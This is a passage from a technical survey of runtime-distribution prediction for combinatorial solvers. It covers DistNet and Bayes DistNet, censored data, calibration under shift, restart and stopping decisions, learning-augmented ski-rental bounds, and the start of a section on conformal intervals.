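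Training on the likelihood, instead of fitting each parameter by a separate regression, affects calibration. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the runtime is normally distributed, and the parameters are the median runtime and the standard deviation σ of the natural log runtime. Suppose runs on each instance stay within about 5% of their median, so σ is 0.05, but a model typically misses the median by 20%. A separate regression for σ would have 0.05 as its target, and typical runs would then lie between three and four standard deviations from the predicted median. This model would get its best log score with a σ of 0.19, which accounts for the model's own error as well as the solver's randomness. Training on the likelihood moves the predicted σ toward that value.

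However, the adjustment is correct only when errors are as large as those in the training data. If the model misses the median by a factor of three on a new family and still predicts σ = 0.19, typical runs will be almost six standard deviations from the predicted median.

### DistNet

DistNet has one input for each feature of the instance, one output for each parameter of the distribution, and two hidden layers of 16 units in between. If instance i has features xᵢ and runtimes tᵢⱼ, training minimizes

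−Σᵢ Σⱼ log p(tᵢⱼ | θ(xᵢ)),

where θ(xᵢ) stands for the network's outputs and p is the density of the chosen distribution. Each run counts as a separate training example, so the method works even with one run per instance, when the two-step approach has no spread to fit.

The family of distributions has to be chosen beforehand. Eggensperger and colleagues fitted four families to the 100 runs of each instance: normal, exponential, lognormal and inverse Gaussian, which has a long right tail. The lognormal had the best or equal best likelihood on all seven data sets. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions, rejected the lognormal for between 0% and 15% of instances, depending on the data set. The test was less likely to reject a poor fit because it used the same 100 runs as the fitting.

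The datasets included only instances that the solver finished within a time limit in all 100 runs. The limit ranged from 60 to 5,000 seconds. If 5% of a solver's runs on an instance exceed the limit, the chance that all 100 finish is only 0.6%, so the filter removed most instances with very heavy tails before training.

The scores below are log scores for the lognormal, averaged over runs, and lower is better. Eggensperger and colleagues multiply each density by the instance's longest observed runtime so that easy instances don't dominate the average. On this scale, a prediction that spreads probability evenly from zero to the longest run would score 0. The "direct fit" column shows the best score any lognormal could get, with parameters fitted to the test instance's own runs. The forests are random forests that predict the lognormal's two parameters separately or jointly.

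| Solver and instances | Direct fit | Separate forests | Joint forest | DistNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clasp, factoring | −0.35 | −0.14 | −0.13 | −0.14 |
| Saps, random SAT | −0.88 | 0.99 | −0.29 | −0.52 |
| Spear, Latin squares | −1.20 | −1.00 | −0.96 | −1.10 |
| YalSAT, Latin squares | −0.78 | −0.49 | −0.74 | −0.75 |
| Spear, graph colouring | −0.93 | 0.82 | 0.26 | −0.47 |
| YalSAT, graph colouring | −0.94 | −0.69 | −0.71 | −0.81 |
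| LPG, travel planning | −0.90 | −0.85 | −0.84 | −0.85 |

DistNet is best or tied for best in every row. The forests did worst on Spear's graph colouring runs, where they predicted poor parameters for instances with very short runtimes. DistNet also needed less data. On Latin squares with YalSAT, it predicted better from 16 runs per instance than the joint forest did from 100, and using only 16 would have saved almost 2,000 hours of processor time.

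Better calibration improves these scores, but they don't measure it separately. DistNet's score for Spear on graph colouring is 0.46 worse than the direct fit's, which could be because the predicted distribution has the wrong median or the wrong width. Eggensperger and colleagues don't report coverage, such as the share of runs below the predicted 90th percentile.

The width of DistNet's predicted runtime distribution, like the variance of a random forest's predictions, combines randomness between runs with uncertainty about the instance. Even a well-calibrated width therefore doesn't show whether a restart would help.

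### Learning from censored runs

Discarding every instance with an unfinished, or censored, run loses the data that took the most computing time to collect. *SATzilla* (2011) describes an earlier method by Schmee and Hahn that keeps these instances. It first fits a model as if each censored run had finished at the cutoff. It then replaces each censored runtime with the model's expected runtime, given that the run lasted beyond the cutoff, and refits, repeating both steps until the values converge. This can work well for predicting means, but filling in a single expected value for each censored run understates how much runtimes vary.

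A more direct solution uses the likelihood. A run that finishes at time t contributes the density f(t), as before, while a run stopped, or censored, at time c contributes the survival probability S(c) = 1 − F(c), the chance that a run lasts longer than c. *SATzilla* credits Gagliolo and Schmidhuber with the first use of censored runtimes as lower bounds for SAT, in 2006.

For example, suppose one run finishes after 100 seconds and the user stops another after 300. If runtimes are exponential with mean β, the density is (1/β)e^(−t/β) and the survival probability is e^(−t/β). The likelihood of the two runs is

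(1/β)e^(−100/β) · e^(−300/β) = (1/β)e^(−400/β),

which is greatest at β = 400. In general, the estimate is the total running time divided by the number of finished runs. The alternatives are more optimistic:

| Treatment of the stopped run | Estimated mean | Predicted chance of finishing in 300 s |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 100 s | 95% |
| Treat it as finished at 300 s | 200 s | 78% |
| Treat it as longer than 300 s | 400 s | 53% |

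The correct likelihood still does not determine the shape of the distribution beyond the cutoff. Suppose runtimes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 seconds up to t = 300, when 5% of runs are still going. The tail might continue as an exponential or follow P(T > t) = 0.05 · √(300/t), which gives an infinite mean. If the user stops every run at 300 seconds, both distributions give the data the same likelihood.

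Some decisions don't depend on the difference. The restart formula uses F only up to the cutoff, so restarting after 300 seconds gives an expected total of 100 seconds with either tail. The user needs the unseen tail only to decide whether to let a run continue past 300 seconds. (A later section covers Run2Survive and restart times chosen from predicted distributions.)

### Bayes DistNet

*Bayes DistNet* (Tuero and Buro, 2021) replaces DistNet's fixed weights with normal distributions, whose means and standard deviations are adjusted in training. To make a prediction, the program samples 16 sets of weights, and the network outputs one runtime for each. In training, the program fits a lognormal or inverse Gaussian distribution to these 16 runtimes and computes the likelihood of the observed runs, using the survival probability for censored ones. Another term in the loss keeps the weight distributions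 close to a prior fixed in advance.

Tuero and Buro's model uses a single spread to represent both the solver's randomness and the model's own uncertainty, so the user can't tell from a wide prediction whether the solver's runtime is erratic or the instance is unlike the training data. In the more obvious design, each set of weights would give a whole runtime distribution. The spread within each distribution would then represent the solver's randomness, and differences between distributions would represent the model's uncertainty. Tuero and Buro considered having the network output distribution parameters, but found that this took a lot of computation and left it for future work.

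The Bayes DistNet paper reports tests on two of the seven data sets, factoring and travel planning. With one training run per instance, the best version of Bayes DistNet scored 0.46 on factoring and 0.52 on planning, compared with 0.74 and 1.11 for the best version of DistNet. With 16 runs, DistNet was slightly ahead.

In a second experiment, they used eight runs per instance and censored up to 80% of the training runs. DistNet also received the censored likelihood, so the comparison is mainly about the weights. Besides the log score, Tuero and Buro report three measures of how far the predicted distribution is from the observed one:

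- The KL divergence is the average gap between the log densities of the actual and predicted distributions, taken over actual runtimes. It is zero if they match.
- The KS distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.
- The mass outside the plausible range is the predicted probability that falls outside the interval from zero to 1.5 times the instance's longest observed run.

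The table gives the results for the lognormal, with Bayes DistNet first and DistNet second. Lower is better throughout.

| Censored training runs | Log score | KL divergence | KS distance | Mass outside range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring, 0% | −0.11 / −0.14 | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 2% / 1% |
| Factoring, 40% | −0.09 / 0.06 | 0.17 / 0.29 | 0.26 / 0.33 | 3% / 11% |
| Factoring, 60% | −0.04 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.49 | 0.28 / 0.46 | 5% / 26% |
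| Factoring, 80% | 0.29 / 0.66 | 0.40 / 0.66 | 0.40 / 0.55 | 16% / 36% |
| Planning, 0% | −0.61 / −0.61 | 0.23 / 0.27 | 0.32 / 0.33 | 0% / 1% |
| Planning, 40% | −0.21 / 0.14 | 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 0.54 | 9% / 25% |
| Planning, 60% | 0.20 / 0.49 | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.53 / 0.63 | 18% / 36% |
| Planning, 80% | 0.93 / 1.33 | 1.18 / 1.45 | 0.68 / 0.76 | 29% / 50% |

Bayes DistNet deteriorates more slowly than DistNet as censoring increases. This advantage is less consistent for the inverse Gaussian distribution, where DistNet had slightly better log scores on factoring at 80% censoring (0.35 against 0.37) and on planning at 60% (0.19 against 0.23).

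The KS distances show that these predictions are rough for individual instances. Even on familiar factoring instances without censoring, the largest error in the predicted chance of finishing by a given time averaged 25 percentage points. Such errors can cancel out across instances, so the model might still be calibrated over the whole data set, but they could badly mislead someone setting a restart time for one instance.

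With heavy censoring, DistNet tended to predict runtimes that were too long. At 80% censoring on planning, it put half its probability outside the range. Lognormal runtimes can't be negative, so all of that probability was on runtimes longer than 1.5 times the longest observed run. With 100 observed runs, the correct share is about 1% at most. A user relying on these predictions might abandon runs that would soon have finished.

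Tuero and Buro used one cutoff for the whole data set, so censoring affected hard instances much more than easy ones. With 80% of runs censored, every finished training run came from the fastest fifth of all runs, while the test used complete runs on instances of every difficulty. The experiment therefore partly tests extrapolation to longer runtimes, though within the same family.

### What weight uncertainty can reveal

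A predicted runtime distribution can have the wrong parameters, belong to the wrong family, or have a tail that did not appear in the training data. Distributions over weights help mainly with wrong parameters. If several sets of weights fit the training runs about equally well but give different runtimes for a new instance, the prediction widens. But if the new instance has familiar features and an unfamiliar runtime, all of them can give similar wrong runtimes. Gaussian processes have the same limitation.

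Tuero and Buro give a favourable example in which they shifted the standardized features of one held-out factoring instance by amounts from −8 to 8. DistNet's predictions stayed narrow, while those of Bayes DistNet became much wider. This doesn't establish calibration, because the shifted features don't correspond to an actual formula whose runtimes could be compared with the predictions. Bayes DistNet's random weights also aren't the only possible explanation for the difference. DistNet's hidden units use an activation function that levels off for large inputs, while those of Bayes DistNet use one that keeps growing, so differences between weight draws can grow with the features.

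If the chosen distribution family is wrong, no choice of weights can correct its shape. Suppose runtimes are exponential with a mean of 100 seconds, but the model uses a lognormal. Even with unlimited data, the best-fitting lognormal implies a mean of 128 seconds without restarts and 81 seconds with a restart every 40 seconds, although the true mean is 100 seconds in both cases. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on 100 runs would rarely detect the mistake, because the two cumulative distributions differ by at most about 7 percentage points and the test needs a gap of about 16 points at the 1% level. Bayes DistNet is somewhat more flexible than DistNet because its 16 outputs need not follow the chosen family exactly, but it still trains on that family's likelihood.

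Uncertainty over a network's weights also can't reveal the shape of a runtime tail that is missing from the training data. If all training runs stop at 300 seconds, the assumed distribution family determines what the model predicts beyond that point. Different weights may give distributions of different widths, but they can't show which tail is right when several give the training data the same likelihood. The only direct remedy is to let some runs continue past 300 seconds.

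Both studies used ten-fold cross-validation within each data set, as the tests of LMPick did, so neither tested a model on a new family of instances. A factoring model, for example, was always tested on factoring formulas. Eggensperger and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes large homogeneous instance sets. They ran Spear and YalSAT on both Latin squares and graph colouring, so they might have been able to run a harder test by training on one set and testing on the other, using whatever features the two share.

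### Evidence from other domains

Between DistNet and Bayes DistNet, researchers studying image and text classifiers tested calibration under shift. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared several methods on increasingly distorted data. They distorted images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities. For a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, they replaced a growing share of the categorical features with random values.

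The table shows the upper quartile of ECE, which a quarter of the distorted test sets exceeded. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a constant fitted on undistorted held-out examples. Dropout averages many predictions, each made with randomly chosen units switched off. An ensemble averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks. Variational inference learns distributions over weights, as Bayes DistNet does.

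| Method | CIFAR-10 images | ImageNet images | Ad clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.288 | 0.164 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.180 | 0.129 | 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.174 | 0.109 | 0.116 |
| Ensemble | 0.110 | 0.053 | 0.141 |
| Variational inference | 0.187 | Not reported | 0.254 |

Every method got worse as the distortion increased, and good calibration on undistorted data usually didn't carry over. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that ensembles were the most robust overall. Results were less encouraging on the ad data, which resemble solver features more than images do. Ensembles had better Brier scores there than a single network, but no better ECE, and temperature scaling made calibration worse. Variational inference failed on these data, with scores matching those of a model that predicts "no click" with near certainty for every ad.

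Later work found that Bayesian methods can reduce accuracy under distribution shift. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) approximated the distribution over weights much more accurately, using far more computation. On heavily pixelated images, the resulting network was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for an ordinary one. If a feature is always zero in training, its weights don't affect the likelihood, so they keep their random prior values and distort predictions when the feature changes. They also found that many approximations that need less computation avoid this problem. DistNet and Bayes DistNet avoid its simplest form by removing nearly constant features, but this makes them ignore any change in those features.

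The advantage of ensembles also turned out to be less general. Ovadia and colleagues had found that doubling a network's width didn't reproduce it, but *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) reports that larger single models can. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) found that ensembling almost always reduced overconfidence on real shifts, but sometimes made models underconfident and didn't clearly help fine-tuned language classifiers. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) still rank ensembling among the most effective methods across eight tasks, and note that improving calibration under shift often worsens it on familiar data. Temperature scaling fitted on clean data remained ineffective in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite image models. Under heavy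 simulated cloud, one model's ECE was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) is the closest parallel to runtime prediction because it tests methods that predict numbers from tables of features. On seven engineering data sets, the 11 methods that always gave an interval had average coverages between 40% and 75% under the most severe shifts, against a target of 95%. Ensembles ranked their errors correctly but made their intervals too narrow. Intervals from tree-based models stopped changing beyond the training range, as the structure of random forests would suggest. The gains from tuning each method on familiar data did not predict improvement under severe shift.

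## Deciding whether to restart, stop or start a computation, 2017 to 2026

A network such as DistNet predicts a runtime distribution F for a new instance. The earlier restart formula uses F to calculate the expected total time for every cutoff, and the user can then pick the cutoff with the lowest. How much an error in F matters depends on whether the user is deciding when to restart, which solver to run, when to give up, or whether to start at all.

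### When restarts help

Lorenz (2017), in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*, worked out which runtime distributions make restarts worthwhile. One simple test compares the median with the mean. As with Hurley and O'Sullivan's hardware formula, restarting at the median m gives an expected total of at most 2m, so restarts help whenever the median is less than half the mean. Nikitin and Belan (2023), in *Constructing efficient strategies for the process optimization by restart*, allow for a delay d at every start. Restarting at the median then helps if

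2(m + d) < mean + d.

The hardware formula has a median runtime of 94 seconds and a mean of at least 1,294 seconds, so restarting would save time even if every start took 18 minutes. This test needs only a lower bound on the mean, so it still works when some runs are censored. But restarts can also help some distributions that fail the test.

Lorenz also proves that the scale of a distribution doesn't matter. If every runtime doubles, the best cutoff doubles too, but restarts are exactly as useful as before. Only the shape counts:

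| Distribution | Restarts help if | Best cutoff in theory |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, log spread σ | Always | Late if σ is small, early if σ is large |
| Generalized Pareto, shape k | k > 0 (a power-law tail) | Zero |
| Weibull, shape k | k < 1 (k = 1 is the exponential) | Zero |

A best cutoff of zero is impossible in practice. A Weibull distribution with k = 0.5 and a scale of 100 seconds has a mean of 200 seconds, but the formula gives an expected total of about 10 seconds when restarting after 1 second, and about 1 second when restarting after 0.01 seconds. The formula relies on the curve's shape near zero, where there are no observed runs, and real solvers need some minimum time. Lorenz corrects for this by shifting the distribution to the right by that minimum. The far left of a predicted distribution can therefore mislead a user about restarts, as the unseen right tail can about letting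 a run continue.

If runtimes are lognormal, restarting at some cutoff always reduces the expected total time, but Lorenz found that the gain is marginal for σ up to about 0.8. He advises against restarting when σ has to be estimated and the estimate is low. The next table, calculated from the restart formula, gives expected total times in multiples of the median.

| Actual σ | No restarts | Cutoff of 4.5 medians, best for σ = 0.7 | Cutoff of 0.35 medians, best for σ = 1.5 |
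|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.28 | 1.27 | 5.15 |
| 1.5 | 3.08 | 1.98 | 1.27 |

Underestimating the spread wastes part of the possible gain. Overestimating it makes the solver four times slower than if the user had never restarted.

This matters because DistNet's predicted width also includes the model's own uncertainty. Suppose a solver's runs have a σ of 0.7 and the model's predicted median is typically off by a factor of 3.8. A calibrated prediction would then have a σ of about 1.5, and the restart rule would set the cutoff at 0.35 predicted medians. But a restart changes only the seed, not the formula being solved. If that formula's actual median is 3.8 times the predicted one, restarting that early makes the solver about 200 times slower than letting it run. A model whose uncertainty correctly rises on a new family can therefore cause very bad restart decisions, unless it separates that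 uncertainty from the variation between runs.

### A restart time for each formula

In *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT*, Lorenz and Nickerl (2019) built a complete system of this kind for probSAT, a local search solver that normally doesn't restart. They generated random 3-SAT formulas with 1,500 to 2,500 variables near the threshold, kept 1,632 that another solver had shown satisfiable, and ran probSAT 300 times on each. A shifted Weibull distribution passed a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on 94% of the formulas, and a lognormal on 78%.

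They estimate that restarting probSAT at the best cutoff for each formula would make it 1.39 times as fast on average. This estimate is optimistic because they chose each cutoff using the same 300 runs on which they measured the gain. Even with exponential runtimes, where restarts gain nothing, using the shortest of 300 runs as the cutoff would suggest a speedup of more than 2 in 39% of samples, because the shortest run is sometimes very short by luck. When they calculated cutoffs from fitted distributions, the speedups were 1.15 to 1.30, depending on which distributions they allowed and how they chose between them.

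The prediction system first uses a random forest to predict from a formula's features whether a Weibull or a lognormal distribution fits its runtimes better. Neural networks for that distribution then predict its parameters. The system uses these parameters to calculate the best cutoff or determine that it should not restart. The forest picked the better-fitting distribution for only 67% of held-out formulas, though a wrong choice often did little harm because both distributions fitted well.

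For the final test, Lorenz and Nickerl generated 100 new satisfiable formulas with the same settings and ran each strategy 100 times per formula. They excluded one formula on which some runs hit the time limit.

| Comparison | Formulas | Average speedup of predicted restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Against no restarts, all formulas | 99 | 1.063 |
| Against no restarts, where the system chose to restart | 69 | 1.108 |
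| Against no restarts, the longest-running of those 69 | 33 | 1.216 |
| Against the universal sequence | 99 | 2.725 |

The overall gain of 6% is statistically significant but small compared with the noise. On the 30 formulas where the system chose not to restart, the two strategies were identical, so the speedup should have been 1, but the first two rows imply that it was about 0.97. Nearly all the benefit came from the 33 hard formulas.

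Lorenz and Nickerl call their strategy very optimistic because it treats the predicted cutoff as the true optimum, and suggest allowing for the networks' inaccuracy. The test didn't include a new family, where that inaccuracy would probably be larger.

### Choosing a solver by expected loss

A predicted distribution can also help a user choose between solvers. *Run2Survive* (Tornede, Wever and colleagues, 2020) predicts one distribution per solver for each instance and picks the solver with the smallest expected loss.

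Their models are random survival forests, which can learn directly from censored runs. Each time a run in a tree's leaf finishes, the method divides the number of runs finishing at that moment by the number still running just before it. The sum of these fractions up to time t is the cumulative hazard H(t), and the estimated chance that a run lasts beyond t is e^(−H(t)). For example, if three of a leaf's five runs finished after 10, 50 and 200 seconds and the other two were stopped at a 600-second cutoff, H at the cutoff is 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 = 0.78, so the estimated chance of a timeout is 46%. The forest averages H over its trees.

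The loss can be the runtime itself, but many competitions and benchmarks penalize timeouts more heavily. The PAR10 score counts a finished run at its actual time and a timeout at ten times the cutoff. Tornede and colleagues also tried risk-averse losses such as t^α, where a larger α gives more weight to long runs.

Suppose solver A always takes 300 seconds, while solver B takes 30 seconds unless it times out at 600. If the loss is the time spent, B is better as long as its chance of a timeout is below 47%. This threshold falls to 25% if the loss is squared time and to 4.5% if it is PAR10. If the forest predicts a 3% chance of a timeout and the correct figure on a new family is 6%, a user who minimizes time still chooses correctly, but one who minimizes PAR10 chooses B when A is better. Risk aversion therefore makes the choice depend on small probabilities, which are hard to check because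 timeouts of an otherwise reliable solver are rare in the training data.

Tornede and colleagues tested three versions on 26 sets of solvers and instances from ASlib, a standard benchmark library for algorithm selection. The share of censored runs ranged from 7% to 73.5% across the sets. All three versions beat the five competing selectors on average rank and on both mean and median normalized PAR10, a scale where 0 means a perfect choice for every instance and 1 means always using the best single solver. The version that tuned its loss function beat the best single solver on all but one set, and no competitor did so on as many.

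The evidence for risk aversion itself is weaker. Compared with minimizing expected runtime, minimizing expected PAR10 did better on 10 sets and worse on 9, and the tuned loss did better on 11 and worse on 7. Tornede and colleagues scored the choices rather than the predicted probabilities, and used cross-validation within each set. The results therefore show that the distributions were useful for ranking solvers on instances from the sets they were trained on, but not whether they are calibrated on new families.

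### When to give up

Run2Survive always runs one of the solvers, and its test sets excluded instances that no solver had solved within the time limit. Without this filter, a user also has to decide whether to try an instance at all and when to give up on it.

Let V be the value of an answer and c the cost of running the solver for a second. The hazard h(t) is the rate at which a run that has lasted until t finishes in the next moment. Continuing for a short time Δ brings an expected gain of h(t)·V·Δ and costs c·Δ. If S(t) is the chance that the run is still going at t, the expected net gain from a plan to stop at time s is

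G(s) = ∫₀ˢ S(t) · (h(t)V − c) dt.

If the hazard only falls, the bracket changes sign at most once, from positive to negative, so G is greatest when h(t)V drops to c. The user should continue while h(t)V exceeds c, and shouldn't start if it is below c at time zero. If the hazard can rise again, this rule may stop too early, because a later period with a high chance of finishing could justify waiting.

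The hazard usually falls when the user doesn't know whether the instance is solvable, because every second without an answer is evidence that it isn't. Suppose an answer is worth 100 units and a second costs 1. A predictor gives a 0.6 probability that an instance is solvable, in which case it finishes at a constant rate of 0.1 per second, and a 0.4 probability that it never finishes. After t seconds without an answer, the probability that the instance is solvable has fallen to

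p(t) = 0.6e^(−0.1t) / (0.6e^(−0.1t) + 0.4),

and the hazard is 0.1·p(t). Continuing is worthwhile while 0.1·p(t)·100 > 1, or p(t) > 0.1. This holds until t = 10 · ln 13.5, about 26 seconds. The expected net gain from the whole plan is 39.6 units per instance.

Now suppose the user applies the same prediction to a new family in which only 5% of instances are solvable. At the start, the hazard is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so a second of running brings an expected 0.5 units and costs 1. The right choice is not to start. A user who follows the old prediction runs each instance for up to 26 seconds and loses about 20 units on average. The loss is much smaller for more moderate shifts:

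| Share of solvable instances | Best time to stop | Net gain if stopping then | Net gain if stopping at 26 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44 s | 75.6 | 72.4 |
| 60% (as predicted) | 26 s | 39.6 | 39.6 |
| 30% | 13.5 s | 10.6 | 6.8 |
| 5% | Don't start | 0 | −20.6 |

If the predicted share is 60% and the actual share is 30%, the calibration error is very large, but the user loses only about 4 units because they still do roughly the right thing. The loss becomes large when the actual share is so low that the user shouldn't have started.

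Calibrated probabilities of solvability aren't enough either. Suppose 60% of the new instances are solvable, but these finish at a rate of 0.01 per second. Stopping at 26 seconds then only breaks even on the solvable instances, and the time spent on the unsolvable 40% brings the average loss to 10.4 units per instance.

The user can at least notice the problem fairly quickly. If the original prediction were right, 44% of runs would end without an answer, and the probability of five such runs in a row would be only 1.7%. In the 5% family, 95% of runs end without an answer. Five failures take 130 units, which is little if hundreds of instances remain.

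Horvitz and Klein (2013), in *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, apply similar reasoning to theorem proving. Their analysis updates the probability that a claim is true from the size of the search space and the progress of the proof, then uses the expected value of further computation to decide how long to continue before acting on a partial result. (Later sections cover early stopping with conformal thresholds and abstention in termination contests.)

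### Limiting the loss from a wrong prediction

The stopping rule relies entirely on its prediction. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys a large theoretical literature on algorithms that instead use a prediction but limit the damage if it is wrong. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2025) formally defines the two standard measures of such algorithms, consistency and robustness. Both are worst-case ratios of the algorithm's objective value to the lowest value possible in hindsight. Consistency is the ratio when the prediction is right, and robustness is the ratio across all predictions, right or wrong.

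The standard example is ski rental. A skier who doesn't know how long the season will last can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for b. A solver user has the same problem if a run may take any length of time, while a fallback method takes b seconds and always gives an answer. Each second of running the solver corresponds to a day of renting, and switching to the fallback corresponds to buying.

Without a prediction, the user can run the solver for b seconds and then switch. This break-even strategy never takes more than twice as long as the best choice in hindsight. Using a prediction can improve on this when the prediction is right, but weakens the guarantee when it is wrong. *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (Shen, Vitercik and Wikum, 2025) explains that any deterministic strategy with a consistency of 1 + λ, for λ between 0 and 1, has a robustness of at least 1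 + 1/λ. For example, a user who wants to take at most 1.5 times the shortest possible time when the prediction is right must accept the risk of taking 3 times the shortest possible time when it is wrong.

Many of these algorithms require the user to set a single level of trust for all predictions. Shen and colleagues instead use the predictor's confidence in each case, as *Optimal Algorithms for Ski Rental with Soft Machine-Learned Predictions* (2019) had already done with a predicted probability. Their predictor outputs the probability v that the solver would need more than b seconds. Suppose the user switches after k seconds, with k less than b.

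- If the solver would have needed more than b seconds, the best cost was b and the user pays k + b, a ratio of 1 + k/b.
- If it would have needed less, the worst case is that it was just about to finish when the user switched. The best cost was then k, and the ratio is 1 + b/k.

If v is calibrated, the expected ratio is therefore at most

1 + v·k/b + (1 − v)·b/k.

This bound is smallest at k = b√((1 − v)/v), where it equals 1 + 2√(v(1 − v)). The break-even strategy has an expected ratio of at most 1 + v, which is the better bound when v is 0.8 or less. Shen and colleagues therefore ignore the prediction and use the break-even strategy when v is at most 0.8, and switch early when v is higher. With calibrated predictions, the expected ratio is never above 1.8, and it approaches 1 as the predictor becomes certain and correct. They also prove that no deterministic strategy can guarantee a lower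 expected ratio from a calibrated v alone.

At v = 0.9, the user switches after b/3. The table shows what happens to the two bounds if 0.9 is the wrong probability for a new family.

| Actual share needing more than b seconds | Bound if switching after b/3 | Bound if switching after b |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.60 | 1.90 |
| 82% | 1.81 | 1.82 |
| 50% | 2.67 | 1.50 |
| 0% | 4.00 | 1.00 |

Overconfidence of 8 percentage points is enough to cancel the advantage in the guarantee. However, these are worst-case bounds, and the actual computing time depends on when the shorter runs would have finished.

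At v = 0.99 the user switches after b/10, and the ratio can reach 11. To limit this, Shen and colleagues include an allowance α for calibration error. The user replaces v by v + α and 1 − v by 1 − v + α in the switching time, and relies on the prediction only when v exceeds (4 + 3α)/5. For α below 1/3, the ratio then cannot exceed 1 + √((1 + α)/α), which is 4.3 for α = 0.1. This limit holds even if the calibration error is much larger than α. The bound on the expected ratio, however, requires α to be at least the largest calibration error at any stated probability. A low ECE doesn't guarantee that this requirement is met, because ECE is an average.

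Shen and colleagues tested the method on Citi Bike rides in New York, where renting means paying by the minute and buying means getting a day pass. Their predictors used features such as the start time, the station and the rider's age. They compared the calibrated method with the break-even rule, a method using yes-or-no predictions and one using conformal intervals. Across a range of pass prices, the calibrated method often had the lowest cost relative to the best choice in hindsight.

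### Using a whole distribution safely

A single probability leaves out information that a predicted distribution contains. Kim and Fan (2026), in *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice*, give an example in which the solver needs either 2b/3 or 2b seconds, with equal probability. The total time averages 7b/6 seconds when switching right after 2b/3 seconds, and 4b/3 seconds with an earlier method based on point predictions, with its trust setting at 1/3.

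An optimal switching time can be very sensitive to small prediction errors. Suppose the fallback takes 100 seconds, and the predictor estimates that half the runs finish in exactly 10 seconds and the rest take 500. It is then best to switch right after 10 seconds, for an expected total of 60 seconds. If the short runs actually take 11 seconds, the user abandons each of them a second too early, and the average total rises to 110 seconds. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) calls an algorithm brittle if its guarantee jumps from the consistency bound to the robustness bound after an arbitrarily small error.

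Cui and Dinitz (2026), in *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality*, protect against this by waiting another √b seconds before switching. In the example, the user switches after 20 seconds and pays 65 if the prediction is right, or 65.5 if the short runs take 11 seconds. They measure the prediction's error η by the earth mover's distance, which is the average number of seconds that probability has to move to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. At most a fraction η/√b of the probability can move by more than √b seconds, and each run in that fraction costs about b extra, which suggests an expected loss of about η√b. They prove a bound of this form, though it is still of order √b when the prediction is perfect.

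They also switch earlier if the predicted chance of still running becomes very small, which keeps the loss within a constant multiple of b log b however wrong the prediction is. The user doesn't need to know η. Cui and Dinitz show that any algorithm whose loss is of order √b under a perfect prediction can have a loss of order b log b under a bad one.

Kim and Fan use a simpler safeguard. They calculate the best switching time from the predicted distribution, then move it into the range from λb to b/λ if it falls outside. The cost is never more than 1 + 1/λ times the lowest cost possible in hindsight, which is 4 times for λ = 1/3.

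### What has to hold on the new family

The restart time of Lorenz and Nickerl, the solver choice in Run2Survive, the stopping rule and the 1.8 bound of Shen and colleagues all require correct probabilities for the user's own instances, so calibration on the familiar family is not enough. The bound of Cui and Dinitz has a less strict requirement, since it weakens gradually as the error grows and then stops getting worse.

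Other guarantees, including the factor of 2 for break-even and the limits set by α and λ, need no calibration. The guarantee for the universal restart sequence doesn't need a prediction either, but the sequence can still take longer than never restarting. In the probSAT experiment, it took about 2.6 times as long. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) attributes such cases to the logarithmic factor and describes a newer strategy whose expected time is within a constant factor of the geometric mean of the runtimes. The geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean and is far below it when the runtimes have a heavy tail.

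A robustness ratio can't usefully bound the loss for a user deciding whether to start. If an instance never finishes, the best choice in hindsight is not to start, which takes no time, so even one second of running gives an infinite ratio. A fixed time limit does cap the loss. In the stopping example, a 10-second limit keeps the loss on any instance from any family to at most 10 units. It reduces the expected loss from 20.6 to 6.7 units on the family where 5% of instances are solvable, but it also reduces the expected gain on the familiar family from 39.6 to 30.1 units.

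## Conformal intervals for runtimes and solver states, 2019 to 2026

The restart times and stopping rules in the previous section need correct probabilities, but so far those probabilities have all come from models that may be wrong. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, produces intervals that keep their stated coverage even if the model is wrong, as long as the new instance resembles a set of held-out ones. Since 2019, statisticians have studied how much coverage is lost when it doesn't. In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied the method to the running times of database queries and the progress of optimisation solvers.

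### From held-out errors to an interval

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works like this for 90% runtime intervals:

1. Fit any runtime model on a set of training instances.
2. Run the solver on 99 other instances, the calibration set, and record how far each predicted log runtime is from the actual one.
3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest.
4. For a new instance, the interval is the predicted log runtime plus or minus that error.

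If the 90th smallest error is 0.6 on the base-10 log scale, a factor of about 4, an instance with a predicted runtime of 100 seconds gets an interval from about 25 to 400 seconds. In general, for n calibration instances and a permitted miss rate of α, the method takes the error whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

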